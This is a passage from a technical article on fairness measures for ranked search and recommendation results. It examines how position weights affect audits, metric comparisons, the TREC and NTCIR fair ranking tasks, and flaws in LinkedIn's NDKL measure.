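| "obamacare continue" | liberal | conservative | liberal |
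| "medicare reform" | strongly conservative | liberal | conservative |

Sapiezynski and colleagues picked these three searches from 1,443 because they illustrated the point best. The three searches show that reversals happen on a real site, but not how often.

The dating data are better evidence on frequency. The researchers ran one search every 15 minutes for a week and collected 672 lists of 100 profiles. With the steepest weights, more lists were unfair to Black users than to others. If users looked at 30% to 45% of the profiles on average, more were unfair to the others, and with the flattest weights the two kinds were about equally common. The result changed with the weights because white profiles held first place in 54% of lists, although they made up 48% of the profiles shown, while Black profiles held more than their share of most of the other high places.

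In a third dataset, from a résumé search engine, the researchers analysed 412 lists with at least 100 candidates each. More lists under-represented women than men for every curve they tried, from one where recruiters see 10% of the candidates on average to one where they see half. About 8% of the lists failed the test under every curve.

A list failed if the group's share of attention differed from its share of the candidates by more than one standard error. For 100 candidates, half of them women, that is 5 percentage points. This limit would suit a simple count of 100 people, but a steep attention curve gives most of the weight to a few places, so the share varies more by chance. If we shuffle 50 women and 50 men at random and use p = 0.9, the women's share of attention has a standard deviation of about 10 points, and roughly 63% of the shuffled lists fail. With p = 0.98, about 8% fail.

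Steeper curves would therefore produce more "unfair" lists even on a site with no bias, so the number of failures under one curve is weak evidence of bias. An imbalance between failures that hurt women and failures that hurt men is better evidence, because luck should produce both equally often. Combining several lists also reduces the effect of luck. When Sapiezynski and colleagues added up repeated dating searches, more of the combined results were fair, although steeper curves required more searches.

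### Whether measures put systems in the same order

A developer often wants to know which of several systems is fairest, and a measure can answer that even if its absolute scores are hard to interpret. Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, tested whether different measures give the same answer. They used four sets of results:

| Task | Groups | Systems | Users or queries |
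|---|---|---|---|
| Book recommendations (GoodReads) | author's gender | 4 | 5,000 |
| Reordering scholarly articles, 2019 | economic development of author's country | 14 | 500 |
| Reordering scholarly articles, 2020 | same | 23 | 195 |
| Searching for scholarly articles, 2020 | same | 5 | 189 |

For each task, the systems were ordered by each measure, and the orders were compared using Kendall's tau, scaled here so that 1 means complete agreement. There was no consensus, and measures that agreed on one task often disagreed on another.

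In this version, AWRF with equal targets and expected exposure loss (EEL) were the pair that agreed most consistently. EEL is the squared distance between the exposure that groups receive and the exposure they would receive if a system sorted by relevance and broke ties at random. Raj and Ekstrand (2022) published a later version of the comparison, with three tasks, in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results*. According to their slides for that version, the most consistent pair was instead AWRF and FAIR, a measure that checks whether the protected group has improbably few members in each prefix of the ranking.

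Two of the tasks had only four or five systems, which makes tau unreliable. With four systems, two random orderings would agree completely one time in 24, and a single reversed pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.67.

In the 2020 version of the comparison, each measure used the weights its inventors chose: geometric for AWRF, logarithmic for the exposure ratios, and either geometric or cascade for EEL. If two measures disagree, the cause could be the weights or the rest of the formula, and the comparison does not separate the two.

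The later version therefore varied the settings one at a time. The slides describe the effects in words:

- Changing the type of curve had a large effect on EEL and on the disparate impact ratio (DIR), which Raj and Ekstrand call the realised utility ratio.
- Changing the stopping probability, which sets how steeply geometric weights fall, affected almost every measure and had an extreme effect on DIR.
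- Changing the patience parameter had a large effect on DIR.
- Changing the length of the list affected FAIR and the ratio measures, but not on the scholarly articles.

DIR probably reacts so strongly because it counts only the exposure of relevant items, and few items have a relevance label. In the book data of the 2020 version, only five books per user counted as relevant. If a group's only relevant book is in tenth place, its weight is 13% of first place's with p = 0.8 but 0.2% with p = 0.5, so lowering p shrinks the group's figure by a factor of almost 70. Raj and Ekstrand add up the exposure over many users and smooth the ratio, which should make the effect less extreme.

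Missing labels caused a problem for the prefix measures too. With cutoffs at every tenth place, a list with fewer than ten people whose group is known counts as perfectly fair. Raj and Ekstrand left these measures out of the 2020 comparison.

### Scores that no system can reach

Measures for individual items in recommender systems have similar problems. Those Rampisela examines use linear, logarithmic or geometric weights, so only some meet the condition for deepness.

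A common fault of fairness measures is that no ranking can reach the score defined as perfectly fair. Suppose a shop with 1,000 products shows ten of them to each of 50 customers. It has 500 places to fill, so at least half of the products get no exposure, and a measure that requires equal exposure will rate every system as unfair. The size of this unavoidable unfairness depends on the position weights. If ten equally good products fill the ten places in a single list, they get equal exposure under uniform weights, but under logarithmic weights the first gets 3.5 times as much as the last.

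Rampisela's rescaling corrects this fault, but the choice of curve matters just as much, because the best attainable list under one curve may not be the best under another. She also corrects measures that divide by zero and one that is insensitive to the top k.

### What TREC and NTCIR chose

Shared evaluation campaigns set the position weights for a whole field, because every participating team uses the same formula. The best-known campaign, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), ran a Fair Ranking Track from 2019 to 2022. The track's first two years used the same scholarly articles as Raj and Ekstrand's comparison, and the 2020 track used EEL (Visser, 2022).

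The last year was about Wikipedia. Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track*, describe two tasks. In the first, a system produced one list of 500 articles that needed work, for a coordinator to share with other editors. In the second, it produced 100 lists of 20 articles for each query, so that different editors could see different lists. The track scored the first task by AWRF times NDCG and the second by EEL. All of these used the weights

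b(k) = 1 / log₂(max(k, 2))

TREC's weights use the older form of the logarithmic curve, under which swapping first and second place has no effect on the score. In the order B A A A B B, ED is +0.060 with the common logarithmic weights and −0.104 with TREC's, so two researchers who both report "logarithmic weights" could name different groups as disadvantaged.

The length of the lists matters even more. For the 500 articles in the first task, the total weight breaks down as follows:

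| Weights | First 10 places | Last 250 places |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2% | 50% |
| TREC | 7% | 41% |
| Geometric, p = 0.95 | 40% | almost 0% |

TREC's curve is much closer to uniform weights than to weights for a reader who gives up after 20 articles. AWRF in this task therefore depended mostly on which articles were on the list and only slightly on which were at the top. The curve may suit a work list that many editors share, since someone will eventually reach article 300, but it would poorly model a person using a search engine.

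Ekstrand and colleagues kept the weights fixed and showed how the order of the systems changed with the choice of groups. In the first task, one of the 27 runs (a run is one system's set of results) came first overall and on every category they tested, including gender, geography and popularity. One of the two runs that tied for second overall would have tied for thirteenth if the track had judged fairness by gender alone. In the second task, the run that came fifth overall came first for fairness between articles early and late in the alphabet.

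Accuracy also influenced the first task's results more than fairness did. NDCG ranged from 0.52 to 0.72 across the runs, while AWRF ranged only from 0.44 to 0.52. At least seven runs had a higher AWRF than the winning run. Two runs with identical scores had the highest AWRF, and one of them, judging by its name, ranked articles by relevance alone.

So a different curve could have changed the winner only by changing AWRF a lot. It could more easily have changed the order lower down, where many runs were almost tied. The published results use only one curve, so they don't show whether either change would have happened.

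NTCIR, a similar campaign based in Japan, took another approach in a web search task about researchers, films and YouTube videos. Tao, Chen and colleagues, in *Overview of the NTCIR-17 FairWeb-1 Task*, scored 28 runs on 45 topics with a measure called group fairness and relevance (GFR). It assumes that a reader goes down the list and stops when a page satisfies her, which happens with a chance of 3/4 for a highly relevant page and 1/4 for a partly relevant one. If s(k) is the chance that she stops at position k, then

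GFR = the sum over k of s(k) × [average of utility(k) and group similarity(k)]

Group similarity is 1 minus the divergence between the groups' actual shares of the top k and their target shares. If there are two groupings, such as gender and career stage, each has its own term in the average.

These weights depend on how relevant the listed pages are. If the first three pages are highly relevant, s(k) is 0.75, 0.19 and 0.05, so three-quarters of the fairness score comes from the first page. If all three are only partly relevant, s(k) is 0.25, 0.19 and 0.14. When a system returns more relevant pages, its fairness score therefore depends mainly on fewer of them.

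For gender, the task used three groups (he, she and other) with equal targets. If the top-ranked page is about one researcher, it can represent only one group, so its similarity to the target is 0.54, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence with base-2 logarithms. If every page is highly relevant and describes one researcher, the gender part of the score cannot exceed about 0.62 in any order. Pages that describe several researchers can score higher.

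The organisers computed utility with two curves, a steep one, 1/k, and a very gradual one, 0.99^k. They thought the gradual curve probably suited the task better, since people looking for information read more than people looking for one particular page. A different run came first on relevance under each curve. The group similarity terms were weighted by s(k) in both versions, so the comparison doesn't show whether another attention curve would have changed which runs were fairest.

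### LinkedIn's measure and the first candidate

Geyik and colleagues introduced NDKL, LinkedIn's version of rKL, in 2019. If KL(k) is the divergence between the groups' shares of the top k and their targets, then

NDKL = [b(1)·KL(1) + … + b(n)·KL(n)] / [b(1) + … + b(n)]

with logarithmic weights. Zero is meant to be perfectly fair.

NDKL always counts the first candidate as unbalanced, which is a common criticism of the measure. If that candidate comes from a group with a target share of t, the group makes up 100% of the ranking at position 1, and KL(1) is ln(1/t). This is zero only if t is 1, so NDKL can never be zero when both groups have a target above zero.

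When two groups are the same size, NDKL's penalty for first place is 0.693 before normalization, whichever group holds it. The fairest possible list of ten, A B A B A B A B A B, has an NDKL of 0.162, and first place accounts for 94% of that. The worst list, which puts all of one group above the other, scores 0.478. In a list of 100, the lowest possible score is about 0.035. An auditor who sees a score of 0.16 therefore needs to know the list's length to tell whether the list is as fair as possible or seriously unfair. If she compares two systems that rank the same people, the first-place penalty is the same for both, so it doesn't affect the difference between their scores.

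It doesn't cancel when the groups are unequal. With targets of 10% women and 90% men, a man in first place adds 0.105 to the sum and a woman there adds 2.303, almost 22 times as much. The next table gives the scores for a list of nine men and one woman.

| Woman's place | NDKL | ED | PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.615 | +0.606 | +1 |
| 4th | 0.065 | −0.026 | +0.333 |
| 10th | 0.099 | −0.184 | −1 |

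NDKL gives its best score when the only woman is ranked fourth, an almost equally good score when she is last, and a much worse one when she is first. This is a more serious problem than its failure to reach zero, because a company using NDKL to choose between two such rankings would prefer the one with her last to the one with her first. ED has the same tendency in a milder form, but its sign at least shows whether she is at an advantage.

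One defence of the measure is that a lone woman in first place is further from proportional exposure than a lone woman in last place. But this means the measure gives its worst score to the list that ranks the woman first, which is the wrong result if the aim is to detect discrimination against women. Averaging an unsigned score such as NDKL over many searches doesn't fix this. The auditor would have to combine the groups' shares over the searches before computing the divergence.

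### Detecting a bias and judging its harm

Simulations can test which fairness measure most reliably detects a known bias put into random lists. The result depends on the bias, so simulation alone may not settle the choice of weights.

In lists of 100 items split into two equal groups, how well a measure can distinguish a small bias from chance depends on how closely the measure's position weights match the pattern of the bias. We can calculate this match as a correlation, and the number of lists the measure needs is inversely proportional to the square of that correlation.

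If group B's chance of holding a place falls in equal steps down the list, PSP matches the bias exactly, while ED with logarithmic weights has a correlation of 0.61 with it. Detecting the bias therefore takes about 2.6 times as many lists with ED as with PSP. If the bias affects only who gets first place, the correlations are 0.17 for PSP and 0.73 for ED, and detecting it takes about 18 times as many lists with PSP as with ED.

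A fairness measure does better on a simulated benchmark when its weights match where in the ranking the designer put the bias. Kuhlman and colleagues used a bias that runs through the whole list, which is reasonable if a system underestimates everyone in a group by a similar amount. A system that treats most candidates fairly but always promotes the same few would need a different simulation.

We could learn from real data which kind of bias is more common, but not which is worse for the candidates. Weights that are good at detecting a bias need not reflect the harm it does. If an employer reads only the first three of 100 applications, a bias that affects the whole ranking harms the candidates it keeps out of the top three, however easy it is to detect lower down. An auditor could reasonably use PSP to find out whether a system treats groups differently, and then use ED, with weights based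 on that employer's reading records, to estimate how much attention candidates lose. The auditor would still have to decide whether attention is what candidates are owed.
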